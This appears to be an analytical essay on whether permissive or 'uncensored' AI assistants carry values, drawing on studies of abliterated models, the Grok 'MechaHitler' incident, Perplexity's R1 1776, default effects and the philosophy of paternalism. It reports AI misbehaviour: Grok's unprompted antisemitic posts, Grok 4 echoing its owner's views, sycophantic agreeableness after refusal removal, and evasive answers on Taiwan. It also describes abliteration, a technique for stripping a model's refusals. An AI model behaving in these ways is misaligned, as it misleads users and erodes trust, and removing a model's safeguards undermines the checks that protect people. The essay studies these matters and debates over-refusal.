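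Bolt had refused only once in 243 open answers to begin with, and its scores barely changed. Whether the question was written in Simplified or Traditional characters mattered far more. The original Bolt agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic with a probability of 0.91 in Simplified and 0.06 in Traditional. On the control questions, every model's scores in the two scripts were within 0.02 of each other, so poor reading of Simplified Chinese can't explain the gap.

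One evasion also remained in Bolt. When Ko asked in Chinese whether they supported Taiwan's independence, both versions usually answered only that they were a language model trained by NVIDIA researchers.

Paired statements showed that the uncensored Bolt had simply become more likely to say yes, whichever side the statement favoured. Its probability of answering yes rose from 0.22 to 0.51 when asked in Traditional characters whether Taiwan is a country, and from 0.42 to 0.60 when asked whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. In an early trial that used single questions, Ko had mistaken a change like the second one for a sign that the refusals had been hiding a pro-Beijing bias.

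These results come from two models and one uncensored version of each, run as heavily compressed copies that fit on a single graphics card. The uncensored Bolt was only partly altered, so a more thorough version might differ more from the original. Ko is also a party to the dispute and openly says that the test favours Ko's own side. When the statements called the state "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" and named the People's Republic in full, every model's score rose by 0.10 to 0.33. These limits make it hard to say exactly how far each model leans towards Beijing. They affect the comparison within each pair less, because the original and the uncensored version answered the same questions.

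### Changes where there was nothing to refuse

Removing refusals may also alter a model's judgement on subjects where it never refused requests. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, named after a popular technique for making uncensored models, Fafuła (2026) tested this with a stock market task. Each model played the research director of an investment fund. For each of 18 weeks, it read briefs on 60 Polish shares and bet on whether each share would rise or fall.

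Fafuła tested Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, each in its original and an uncensored version, and ran every decision five times, for a total of 21,600. The original models made half of these decisions and never refused. Weekly share price movements are close to random, and no version showed any skill at predicting them, so a consistent difference between two versions reflects their inclinations rather than predictive skill.

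The uncensored Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the uncensored Qwen 7.4 points more often. Each model also had to write a sentence admitting the weak point in its own decision, and both uncensored versions used fewer words of doubt in that sentence than the originals did. On a scale from 0 to 1, stated confidence rose by 0.109 in Qwen and fell by 0.008 in Gemma.

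Both versions of each model received the same briefs, and the uncensored ones were more optimistic even in the weeks when the market fell, by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. The 15.4 percent rise in the Warsaw market's main index over the period therefore doesn't explain their greater optimism. General damage to the models also seems unlikely, since the uncensored Qwen followed its instructions as well as the original did.

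Fafuła gives two reasons to doubt that uncensored models merely say what the originals were holding back: the originals had nothing to hold back in this task, and freer speech should have made both models more confident. The first reason is good. The second is weaker because it depends on Gemma's loss of confidence, which was statistically clear but tiny.

The optimism finding is the firmest because Fafuła predicted it in advance. A prediction about very low confidence failed, and the findings on wording are exploratory. The study covers one task, in Polish, with uncensored models from a single supplier. An earlier trial had produced a striking result about doubt, but most of it disappeared when Fafuła replaced a badly matched pair of compressed models. Ko's compressed models therefore also call for some caution.

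Optimism about Polish shares is not a value like piety or liberty, but it could still affect advice. A hopeful assistant would give a different answer than a wary one to someone who asks whether a person they met online is probably genuine. Fafuła allows that the shift might be a general agreeableness that isn't specific to finance, which would fit with Bolt answering yes to everything more often. If so, removing refusals would bring a model closer to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when that makes its answers less accurate. Two studies of such different tasks can only suggest this, and nobody seems to have tested either model on the savings request.

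### Whose values prevail?

A defender could accept that models have leanings but say these don't matter much, because a permissive assistant follows the user's lead. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this from ten-turn conversations, though it tested ordinary models, not uncensored ones.

The conversations involved two conflicts from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. One was roughly between wanting to choose for oneself (self-direction) and wanting safety and stability (security). The other was between concern for the welfare of all (universalism) and power. The assistants were one Qwen model and two of Meta's Llama models, and another model played the user. The researchers trained a simple program to estimate, from the assistant's internal activity, which value was stronger at each turn.

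With no instructions to favour either side, all three models leaned towards self-direction over security and universalism over power, though the second leaning was weak in two of them. *AI and My Values* (2026) similarly found that models inferring the values of 20 people from their casual chats tended to overstate how much those people cared about autonomy and understate how much they cared about tradition and power, probably because of the models' training data.

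When only the simulated user pushed for a value, the assistants moved towards it. A user who pressed for power could make an assistant favour power on average. A user who pressed for security weakened the preference for self-direction but did not reverse it. The defender is therefore partly right, because users have a lot of influence, though less over strong leanings than weak ones.

Liscio and colleagues then steered the assistant towards one value while the user argued for the opposite. They tested 48 cases, covering three models, two conflicts and four steering methods, each tried in both directions. In 39 of them, the side that agreed with the model's original leaning prevailed on average, and it made little difference whether that side was the assistant's instructions or the user.

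Instructions that went against the leaning could also wear off. In one case, a system prompt told the smaller Llama model to favour power, and the user wanted power too. The model followed the prompt for several turns but had drifted back to universalism by the seventh.

A model simulated the users in this study, the conversations were in English, and nobody checked the measuring program against human judgement. Real people may be more or less persuasive than simulated ones.

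Ko's results support the defender's case more. Ko raised the uncensored Qwen's scores to between 0.93 and 0.97 with a four-sentence system prompt, which stated that Taiwan is a sovereign state and that the assistant may explain Beijing's claims but not present them as fact. This supports Hartford's argument that people need an uncensored model as a base for their own alignment, since a model that already has leanings can still be easy to reshape. But the prompt more or less supplied the answers to the test, which used only single questions. The drift in the Llama model suggests that such instructions may hold less well over a long conversation. Users who don't know about the leaning also won't write a prompt to correct it.

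### When loosening a model means steering it

Companies sometimes try to make a model say things it would otherwise avoid. In two well-known cases from 2025, the company had to tell the model what to do instead.

The first involved xAI's assistant Grok, which also replies to posts on the social network X. Over the Fourth of July weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. On July 8, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line the same day, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that Grok made some of the antisemitic posts without prompting from users.

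It isn't certain that this line was the cause. In its apology, xAI blamed a software update that was active for 16 hours and was separate from the underlying language model (KOST 103.5, *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025). Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Czopek, in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025), concluded that Grok's training and the material it gathers probably also contributed.

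Even by xAI's account, though, the company had been telling Grok how to behave. ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* quotes instructions to reply "just like a human" and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Telling a model not to worry about offending one group puts bluntness above tact, treats that group's feelings as less important, and loosens the model in only one direction.

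To repair Grok, xAI had to steer it more. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports that the revised system prompt included a similar line about politically incorrect claims, but asked for empirical evidence to support them. It also allowed Grok to ignore users who demanded a partisan answer to a subjective political question, and to look for a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" instead. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* reports that xAI also admitted its newer model, Grok 4, had been aligning itself with what Musk "might have said on a topic". New instructions told the model to rely on its own analysis rather than on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

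The second case turned out much better. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a strong model for mathematics and programming that refused many political questions or answered them with the Chinese Communist Party's line. Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained it and published the result as R1 1776, a name that recalls the year of the American Declaration of Independence. On the model's page, *R1 1776*, Perplexity says that the retraining removed the party's censorship and that the model provides "unbiased, accurate, and factual information".

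eWeek describes how the two versions handled a question about Taiwan and the chip company Nvidia. R1 avoided any financial prediction and repeated China's claim to Taiwan. R1 1776 gave a detailed financial analysis and warned that China might retaliate against American firms. For someone who wants to know about the financial risk, the second answer is clearly more useful.

To remove the censorship from DeepSeek R1, Perplexity needed new answers on about 300 censored subjects, and somebody had to decide which answers were good. The company has not disclosed exactly where the answers came from, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. Accuracy is the right standard for a question about whether soldiers shot protesters in 1989, and a model that meets it is better than one that repeats a government's denial. But accuracy can't settle who ought to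 decide Taiwan's future, and Ko recommends scoring questions like that separately, as matters of stance.

Perplexity's own test would not have detected the difference, because it measured willingness to answer. The company used more than 1,000 examples to check how often the model evaded a question or gave an overly sanitised answer. Ko's uncensored Qwen was willing to answer, and might have done well on such a test while telling users that Taiwan belongs to the People's Republic of China.

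### Carrying values and imposing them

Perplexity and xAI chose what their models should say. Proponents of permissive models can reply that most of a model's leanings come from its training text, so nobody imposes them.

The evidence suggests that many leanings come from the training data. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the texts used to train three openly documented families of models. Most took no political side. Among those that did, left-leaning texts outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by between 1.66 and 6.29 to one. They then asked the models about 239 policy statements from European voting guides and compared the models' positions on eight issues with those in the texts. The correlation averaged 0.88 and was already strong in most of the base models, before any post-training.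 A correlation over eight issues can't prove that the texts caused the leanings, but it is what one would expect if they did.

Ko found a similar pattern in 740,000 Chinese web pages. Among pages that mentioned Taiwan, those in Simplified characters used Beijing's political vocabulary 3.7 times as often as those in Traditional characters. Neither Bolt nor Qwen was trained on this collection, but the Chinese text they were trained on probably wasn't very different.

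These findings are evidence against the idea that a neutral model lies beneath the refusals. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) lists this idea as one of the six. Post-training changes the same stored numbers that hold the model's knowledge, so it isn't a removable filter. The base model wasn't neutral to begin with, because it already reflects the norms and omissions of its data.

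It is still useful to distinguish carrying a value from imposing one. A model carries a value if its answers regularly lean toward it. Someone imposes a value on users if they choose that leaning, or knowingly leave it in place, and users can't easily notice or change it. Chinese regulators impose a view of Taiwan on the users of Chinese AI services. Bolt regularly endorses the same view in Simplified characters, but it seems merely to carry it. NVIDIA says it tested for unwanted bias only in English, and there is no sign that anyone there wanted this result, so it would be unfair to accuse the company of siding with Beijing.

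But even if this reply is right, a permissive model still carries values, contrary to the claim these studies were testing. The reply supports at most the further claim that the designer makes no value choice, and only to a limited extent. Developers decide which texts to collect and which to filter out. They also assemble the much smaller post-training datasets, which leaned further left than the pretraining data in the one model family where Ceron and colleagues could examine them. The extra optimism in Fafuła's uncensored models came from the alteration itself, so the people who removed the refusals introduced it, though unintentionally.

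Ignorance of a leaning also stops being an excuse once someone has documented it. Before anyone had compared Bolt's answers in the two scripts, NVIDIA could reasonably say it was unaware of the gap. Now that Ko has published the numbers, the company can correct the model, warn its users or leave things as they are. Whichever it chooses, it is deciding what people who write in Simplified characters will be told.

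Users also differ in how well they can protect themselves. Someone who downloads several models, compares them and writes their own system prompt has a lot of control over the values they end up with, so it would be odd to say anyone imposed those values on them. People who open a permissive app because its maker advertises it as neutral have less control and less reason to check whether it leans one way.

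## Why is a default a value choice?

Developers have to choose an assistant's default behavior for people who never open its settings. They still have to do this if they remove the refusals, because an assistant that refuses nothing still gives answers of some length, agrees with people more or less readily, and either mentions a risk nobody asked about or doesn't. The need to choose defaults is probably the most serious difficulty for the claim that the designer of a permissive assistant makes no value choice.

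### Starting points nobody can avoid

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler made the general argument with the example of a company cafeteria. The order of the food affects what people take. The director could arrange it to make customers healthier, to match what they would probably have picked anyway, or at random, but the food has to go in some order. Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, argue roughly as follows:

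1. People often have no settled preference, so the starting point influences what they choose.
2. There has to be some starting point.
3. So whoever sets it influences people's choices, intentionally or not.
4. Since influence is unavoidable, they should pick a starting point that makes people better off and leave everyone free to choose differently.

In a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Sunstein applied the argument to private institutions as well as governments, so it covers AI companies. Its last step is a recommendation, which a developer can reject while accepting the rest. But the third step already undermines the neutrality claim, provided that defaults influence people.

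### How much defaults matter

The best-known evidence concerns organ donation. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be donors. One group imagined living in a place where people had to opt in to be donors, and 42 percent did. A second group imagined a place where everyone was a donor unless they opted out, and 82 percent stayed in. A third group had to choose with no default, and 79 percent agreed to donate. Either answer took about the same effort in all three groups.

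Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries and found that between 4 and 28 percent of people had consented to organ donation in the four countries that required them to opt in, compared with between 86 and nearly 100 percent in the seven that presumed consent. The higher figures include people who never considered the matter, and the countries differ in many other ways. The effect on actual donations is harder to determine. Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020), in *Does changing defaults save lives?*, reviewed the evidence and found that donation and transplant rates are higher under presumed consent, but that it is one factor among many.

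The main source on defaults in general is *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 58 earlier studies with 73,675 participants. It found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for behavioural research. According to a summary from Columbia Business School, this means that people choosing between two options pick the preselected one about 27 percent more often.

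The effect also varies widely. Several of the 58 studies found no significant effect, and two found that people moved away from the default. White et al. (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, quote an earlier claim that default effects are "powerful and law-like" and point out that chance explains almost none of the variation between the studies in the meta-analysis (I², the usual statistic for this, was 98 percent). A developer who knows only the average effect therefore knows little about what any particular default will do.

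The average itself may be too high. Studies that find no effect often stay unpublished, so averages of published studies tend to exaggerate. Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open. A 2022 meta-analysis of 447 nudge effects reported an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected for the missing studies and got 0.04. Another team got −0.01, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reached a similar result for attempts to change climate-related behaviour without paying people.

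These corrections cover nudges of every kind, including reminders and information labels, so they don't show that defaults do nothing. The statistics blog Data Colada has criticised averaging such different things. PsyPost's *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging* quotes Maier and colleagues as accepting that some nudges may work even though the average is near zero. Defaults are among the nudges more likely to work. Still, 0.68 is probably an overestimate, and it may not carry over to AI assistants.

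### Why people stay with the default

Jachimowicz and colleagues discuss three explanations, all of which could apply to an assistant.

The simplest reason people keep a default is that changing it takes effort. They have to know the setting exists, find it and decide what to choose instead. People may also read the default as advice, assuming that whoever chose it knows what works best. A user who gets no warning about a money transfer could reasonably infer that the assistant noticed nothing wrong. Finally, people can use the default as a reference point for judging the alternatives, and they tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Someone used to an agreeable assistant may find a franker one worse, while someone who started with the franker one might find the agreeable one insincere.

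Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had larger effects when people seemed to take them as a recommendation or as the way things already were. But most of the original studies didn't test why their defaults worked, so the team had to judge this afterwards. Lemken notes in *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* that the team advised caution about this part of the analysis.

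In a later review, *Defaults and donation decisions* (2004), Johnson and Goldstein suggest that people often construct their preferences in response to the question. If so, the developer can't simply set the default to match what users already want, because some users will have no particular preference until the assistant gives them something.

### A million users

Suppose a million people use an assistant, and 5 percent of them change any given setting. A protective feature, such as a warning about fraud when someone asks for help sending money, reaches 950,000 people if it starts on and 50,000 if it starts off. Everyone can use the feature either way, but the developer's choice of default changes the number of people it reaches by 900,000.

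The 5 percent is an assumption. No company seems to have published the share of users who change an assistant's settings, and the size of the default's effect depends on that share. If a share *a* of users would switch the feature off when it starts on, and a share *b* would switch it on when it starts off, the default determines the setting for the remaining 1 − *a* − *b*. In the illustration, that is 1 − 0.05 − 0.05, or 90 percent. In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, 18 percent opted out and 42 percent opted in, which leaves 40 percent.

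The default would stop mattering only if *a* and *b* added up to 1, so that the same number of people ended up with the feature whether it started on or off. That seems unlikely for a setting in a menu. Even in the experiment, where people had to answer the question, the default moved 40 percent of them.

### The defaults of an assistant that never refuses

A strictly permissive assistant needs a starting position on at least the following, and each of them could affect the savings request:

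- Tone. A warm, excited reply can come across as approval of the plan.
- Length. A short answer respects the user's time but has less room for anything they didn't ask about.
- Agreement. If the user adds that this is surely true love, the assistant can agree or say that it has no way of knowing.
- Follow-up questions. "Have you met in person?" would draw attention to the main danger, and "Shall I make it more affectionate?" would help the plan along.
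- Memory. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations might know that the same person asked for money twice last month. One that forgets them is better for privacy.
- Risks. The assistant can mention the signs of fraud unasked, or only if the user asks about them.

Companies often change these defaults, and for everyone at once. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that the company made ChatGPT's default personality more conversational in January. In March it reduced what it called unnecessary caveats, and two weeks later it cut back on teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…". It also shortened one model's thinking time because users seemed to prefer speed. It accidentally shortened the longer setting that some people had deliberately chosen as well, and did not fix this until February 4.

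On October 29, OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people who use ChatGPT free, on its cheapest plan or without signing in. The main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans did not change, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). For a while at least, how much ChatGPT flattered people depended partly on what they paid.

Most of these changes look like improvements, and few people will miss the teasers. Users can also choose another style in the settings. But someone has to decide which caveats are unnecessary, and that is a judgement about what users need to hear. A permissive developer who removes all caveats also makes that judgement.

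A developer could try to leave the model's behavior to the system prompt, as Nous Research largely does with Hermes 3. The default is then an empty system prompt, and how the model behaves with it depends on its training, including any leanings of the kind that Ko and Fafuła measured.

### Fixed limits and adjustable defaults

OpenAI and Anthropic both distinguish a few fixed limits from a much larger number of defaults, but they differ in how much they write down.

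In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. An instruction at a higher level overrides a conflicting one at a lower level. In the table, "businesses" means outside developers who build products on OpenAI's models. The examples for businesses and users are illustrations.

| Level | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, in any conversation | No help with biological weapons |
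| System | OpenAI | Rules that vary with the user's age |
| Developer | OpenAI and the business | A shop's assistant discusses only the shop's products |
| User | The business, or the user by explicit instruction | The assistant stays objective |
| Guideline | The business or the user, even by a hint | The assistant avoids swearing |

OpenAI wrote that it prefers to put as many instructions as possible at the lowest level, to empower users and "avoid being paternalistic". It also explained that it writes defaults because a model that worked out what users want afresh each time would be unpredictable. For example, someone who asks for code might want an explanation with it or just the code. The model must supply the code in some form, which is an example of Sunstein and Thaler's second step.

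Several of OpenAI's choices about the levels are value judgements. It gives businesses wide latitude to restrict their users, trusting that excessive restrictions will make a business "less competitive in an open market". When two root principles conflict, the model should do nothing, which treats inaction as the safer mistake. In its March essay on the Model Spec, OpenAI says the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company if a user asks for one, and that first asking the user to justify the business ethically would be a violation. The best-known restrictive assistant therefore has a permissive default here, which OpenAI defends on grounds of intellectual freedom.

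After two smaller updates, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The new text rests on five values: being faithful to what people intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open, supporting human agency and showing care. The division of authority is much the same. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, businesses direct their products within them, and users direct the work within both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice.

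Two of the revisions matter for neutrality, though. OpenAI added defaults on supporting human agency (people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves) and on following relevant social norms. Social norms differ, for example on whether people should consult relatives before parting with their savings. OpenAI also retired most of its detailed guidance on style. The model still has a style, but training now determines more of it, and the public can read less about what OpenAI intended.

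Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) contains a short list of hard constraints, things Claude should never do whatever the instructions. For nearly everything else, Anthropic relies on Claude's judgement. It describes considerations for Claude to weigh, and hopes Claude will understand them well enough to construct any rules Anthropic might have written. Businesses can adjust Claude's defaults within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust them further within what the business allows. For example, a user can ask for harsh feedback or, if there are no signs of danger, ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal troubles.

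Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* concedes that firm rules are more predictable, transparent and easy to test, but argues that they can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. In the case of the savings request, a written rule about large transfers would let users find out in advance whether the assistant would warn them, and complain about the rule if they disliked it. An assistant using judgement might treat the fiancé of four years differently from the stranger the user met four weeks ago, if the user mentions either, but users would find it harder to know what the default was.

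A developer who wanted no fixed limits could move every instruction to the bottom of OpenAI's table. Every instruction would then be an adjustable default, and the choice of defaults would matter more than it does in a restrictive assistant.

### Influencing people and imposing on them

Critics of Sunstein and Thaler think the argument proves less than it seems to. In their 2010 article *To Nudge or Not to Nudge*, the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch object that the inevitability of influence does not make paternalism inevitable. The weather shapes our choices without anyone imposing anything on us, which is different from one person deliberately shaping another's choice. An essay at Cato Unbound, a debate site run by a libertarian think tank, adds that calling paternalism inevitable is itself framing, because it encourages people to ask only how to be paternalistic and not whether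 to be.

They are right that Sunstein and Thaler use the word "paternalism" too broadly. OpenAI wasn't being paternalistic when it shortened its model's thinking time, because it was responding to users who seemed to like faster answers and overrode no one's choice except by accident. A company that keeps answers short to save on computing isn't being paternalistic either, since it is acting for its own good.

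But a default can be a value choice without being paternalistic. The company that shortens its answers has put speed or cost ahead of thoroughness, whatever its motive, and could have done the opposite. The objection is strongest for defaults that nobody considered. If a developer has never thought about whether its assistant should mention fraud, the assistant's silence is more like an accident than a policy. But a developer who advertises an assistant that never warns people has certainly thought about whether it should.

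Whether such a default also imposes a value depends on how easily users can notice it and change it.

### An easy way out

Sunstein and Thaler put great weight on people's freedom to reject the default, which is why they call their view libertarian. A permissive developer could similarly argue that anyone who wants warnings can ask for them. This argument has considerable merit. A user who can switch something off in five seconds has a much weaker complaint than one who can't switch it off at all, and a company that offers that option shows that it doesn't insist on its own view.

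The reply is less convincing for missing features than for unwanted ones. A user irritated by an unwanted warning can look for the switch, but users don't notice a missing warning. The victim of a romance fraud, for example, won't look for a fraud setting, because they don't believe there is any fraud. Unwanted warnings are therefore easier for users to correct than missing ones, which is a reason to start with the warning on, particularly when the company doesn't know how old the user is. This reason isn't conclusive, because if an assistant warns about everything, people learn to skip the warnings, including the ones that matter.

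Users also need a way to change the default that works. Someone using a shop's AI assistant may not be able to change what the shop has fixed, and OpenAI's accident with thinking times affected the very people who had chosen for themselves.

### Asking everyone to choose

A developer could avoid preselecting anything by making people decide. Johnson and Goldstein's third group shows that this can work. With no default, 79 percent said they would donate, which suggests that the opt-in version had considerably understated people's willingness. An active choice also gives the company better information than a default, because silence no longer counts as an answer. *In the Literature* (2005), an article in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, treats the version without a default as a neutral question, though it notes that the sample was small.

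Somebody still has to write the question. "Would you like protection from fraud?" and "Should the assistant comment on your private decisions?" could describe the same feature but would surely get different answers. Kessler and Roth (2025) observe that many attempts to increase organ donation over the past two decades have concentrated on how to frame the registration question. If Johnson and Goldstein are right that people construct their preferences in response to questions, no wording can be entirely neutral.

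Asking users to choose every setting would also take too many questions. A new user might answer two or three, but would probably click through forty about things like tone, memory and length without reading them. Sunstein and Thaler suggest setting a default at whatever most people would pick if they had to choose, which a company could find out by asking a sample of its users. That rule is sensible for the length of answers but more doubtful for fraud warnings, because a majority who find the warnings mildly annoying could outvote a minority who stand to lose everything they own. Counting preferences doesn't settle how to weigh that annoyance against those losses.

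For a few important matters, though, asking users is probably the best option. An assistant could ask new users once whether it should warn them when it sees signs of fraud. They would answer calmly, before any criminal had reached them, and a later warning would follow their own instruction. Asking would suit both the recovering gambler who wants an assistant that argues and the person who never wants to hear an objection. But some people will close the window without answering, and the developer will have to decide whether they get the warning.

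## When is refusing someone paternalistic?

Users who chose to receive fraud warnings have little reason to complain when one appears. Complaints about paternalism come from people who never asked for protection. Altman and OpenAI both want to avoid paternalism, but people also use the word loosely for any refusal they dislike, including refusals unrelated to the user's own good. Philosophers also disagree about what makes paternalism wrong.

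### Mill's bridge

Much of the debate goes back to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which argued that society may compel people to do something, or stop them from doing it, only to prevent harm to others. Under this harm principle, a person's own good is not a sufficient reason for compulsion. When an act concerns only the person who does it, others may only advise them, argue with them or keep away from them. Mill applied the principle only to adults because he thought children needed protection from their own actions as well as from other people.

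Mill's best-known example is a person about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn them, anyone may seize them and turn them back without really infringing their liberty, "for liberty consists in doing what one desires", and they do not desire to fall into the river. But if the bridge is merely risky, only the person crossing can judge whether the risk is worth taking. Others should then warn them and let them go, unless the person is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

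The example supports giving a warning in response to the savings request. An assistant that answers in text always has time to warn, so the emergency that justified grabbing the walker doesn't arise. The assistant also can't be certain that the recipient is a criminal. The exception for excitement or absorption is harder to apply, because someone a criminal has courted for months may be in that state, but so may anyone who has recently fallen in love. Telling them apart requires a test of decision-making capacity.

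Mill reasoned in the same way about shops that sell poison. The law may require a label, because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the product is poisonous. Requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale would go too far, because it would make legitimate purchases expensive and sometimes impossible. He also opposed limiting the number of pubs to reduce temptation, because he thought it inconvenienced everyone when only some people drink too much, and treated working people like children. Proponents of permissive assistants could make a similar argument against guardrails, since refusals inconvenience many people who were never in danger.

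### Which response is paternalistic?

Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), took Mill's principle as a starting point for a more exact account. Dworkin's later article for a reference work, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, proposes three conditions. One person acts paternalistically towards another by doing or omitting something when:

1. the act or omission interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy;
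2. the other person has not consented to it;
3. the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve the other person's welfare, or promote their interests or values.

Omissions count, so a refusal can be paternalistic. Refusing the savings request clearly meets the second condition, because the user asked for the opposite. It meets the third if the company refuses in order to protect the user's savings, but not if it refuses because it fears a lawsuit. The first condition is difficult to judge, because a refusal leaves the user free to write the message themselves.

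A warning does not meet the first condition. Dworkin thinks a warning label on a cigarette packet does not interfere with smokers' liberty or autonomy, and a sentence about the signs of fraud is much like that label.

Writing the message without comment is not normally paternalistic either, but it can be. Dworkin counts withholding information as an interference if the person has a right to the information, as when a doctor hides a diagnosis to spare a patient's feelings. Suppose a developer trains an assistant to keep quiet about signs of fraud because bad news makes people unhappy. That silence would be paternalistic if users have a right to that information.

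The most paternalistic response would be to pretend to help but deliberately write a confusing message so that the transfer fails. Dworkin lists lying among the clear cases of interference. The user also would not know to look for help elsewhere, as they would after an open refusal.

### Soft and hard paternalism

The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft from hard paternalism. A soft paternalist steps in only when a choice is not informed and voluntary, or for long enough to find out whether it is. A hard paternalist will sometimes step in even when the choice is informed and voluntary. In Dworkin's version of the bridge example, the walker speaks only Japanese and nobody nearby can explain the danger. A soft paternalist would hold the walker back until someone could confirm that the walker knew about the danger, and would then let them cross, even if they intended to die. A hard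 paternalist might still stop them.

Feinberg, quoted in Begon's *Recent Work on Paternalism*, treats soft and hard paternalism differently because choices that arise from ignorance or coercion may be as "alien to [us] as the choices of someone else". According to Coons and Weber's *Paternalism*, he even questioned whether soft paternalism is paternalism.

An assistant that asks "Have you met this person?" before writing the message is acting as a soft paternalist would. If the user explains that they have met the recipient, know about romance fraud and still want to send the money, an assistant that refuses for the user's own good is acting as a hard paternalist would. A flat rule against such messages also looks like hard paternalism, because it applies regardless of what the user knows. Soft paternalists can still defend the rule because, as Begon notes, their reasoning can support a general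 ban on a harmful activity if people often take part in it involuntarily.

Some critics think soft paternalism is too intrusive because Feinberg's conditions for a voluntary choice are so demanding. The person must not be coerced, ignorant of the relevant facts, emotionally disturbed or reasoning badly, and must have considered the matter carefully. Few decisions meet all these conditions, so Feinberg treated voluntariness as a matter of degree, and someone has to decide how much is enough. Begon warns that whoever sets the threshold may build in their existing mistrust of certain groups. For example, an assistant might question 75-year-olds about their money transfers more closely than 35-year-olds. Some people also value being impulsive and don't want anyone to check whether they have thought things through.

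Other critics think soft paternalism protects people too little, since it allows them to do almost anything to themselves once their choice is voluntary enough. The philosopher Richard Arneson objects that a choice that just fails this test may be almost identical to one that just passes, yet others may block the first and must permit the second. This criticism has less force against warnings, because an assistant can give one in either case without blocking anything.

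### Can the user go elsewhere?

If paternalism is wrong because it interferes with liberty, it matters whether the user has alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liberalism* (1996) quotes Isaiah Berlin's view that people are unfree to the degree that others prevent them from doing what they could otherwise do. After a refusal, the user can still write the message unaided or ask another company's assistant, as they could before, so the refusal delays them by a few minutes.

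This will not be true of every user or every request. Someone who can't type or read easily may depend on one assistant for all their correspondence. If every company refused the same request, or a law required them to, the user would have nowhere else to go. Mill thought that measures making a product impossible or difficult to obtain infringed the buyer's liberty, not the seller's. Dworkin calls a law of this kind impure paternalism, because it restricts one group to protect another. A ban on making cigarettes, for example, restricts manufacturers to protect smokers.

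Philip Pettit and other republican philosophers (the name has nothing to do with the American party) argue that people are unfree when someone else has arbitrary power over them, even if that person never interferes with them. On this view, people who rely on one company's assistant for banking, schoolwork and medical appointments have reason to worry even if it has never refused them anything. Weidmann has a similar worry about the power of a few companies.

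But a permissive service doesn't solve the republican problem, because the company that runs it could add a filter tomorrow without asking anyone. Even with an assistant that refuses some requests, users escape that power if they run a downloaded model on their own machines, and they reduce it if they can easily switch to another company. Published rules that a company can't alter at will would also help.

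### What a refusal implies about the user

A refusal can be insulting even if the user loses nothing by it. Suppose a friend asks you to help put up some shelves, and you refuse because you think they ought to learn carpentry and won't do so without a push. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin calls this paternalistic. You have put your judgement in place of your friend's on a matter that was theirs to decide, even though you haven't forced them to do anything and they could ask someone else. Refusing because you were busy would not have been insulting.

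Jonathan Quong gives a similar example, in which he won't lend someone £50 because he fears they will spend it on heroin. For Quong, an act is paternalistic when it aims to improve someone's life and rests on a negative judgement about their ability to manage the matter well, assuming they have the relevant information. He objects to paternalism because it treats adults as if they lacked the ability to pursue their own good.

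Quong's condition about information helps with the savings request because a victim of a skilled criminal lacks a crucial fact through no fault of their own. Telling them about the signs of fraud therefore need not imply that they reason badly. A company that still refuses once the user knows the facts can less easily deny that it distrusts their judgement.

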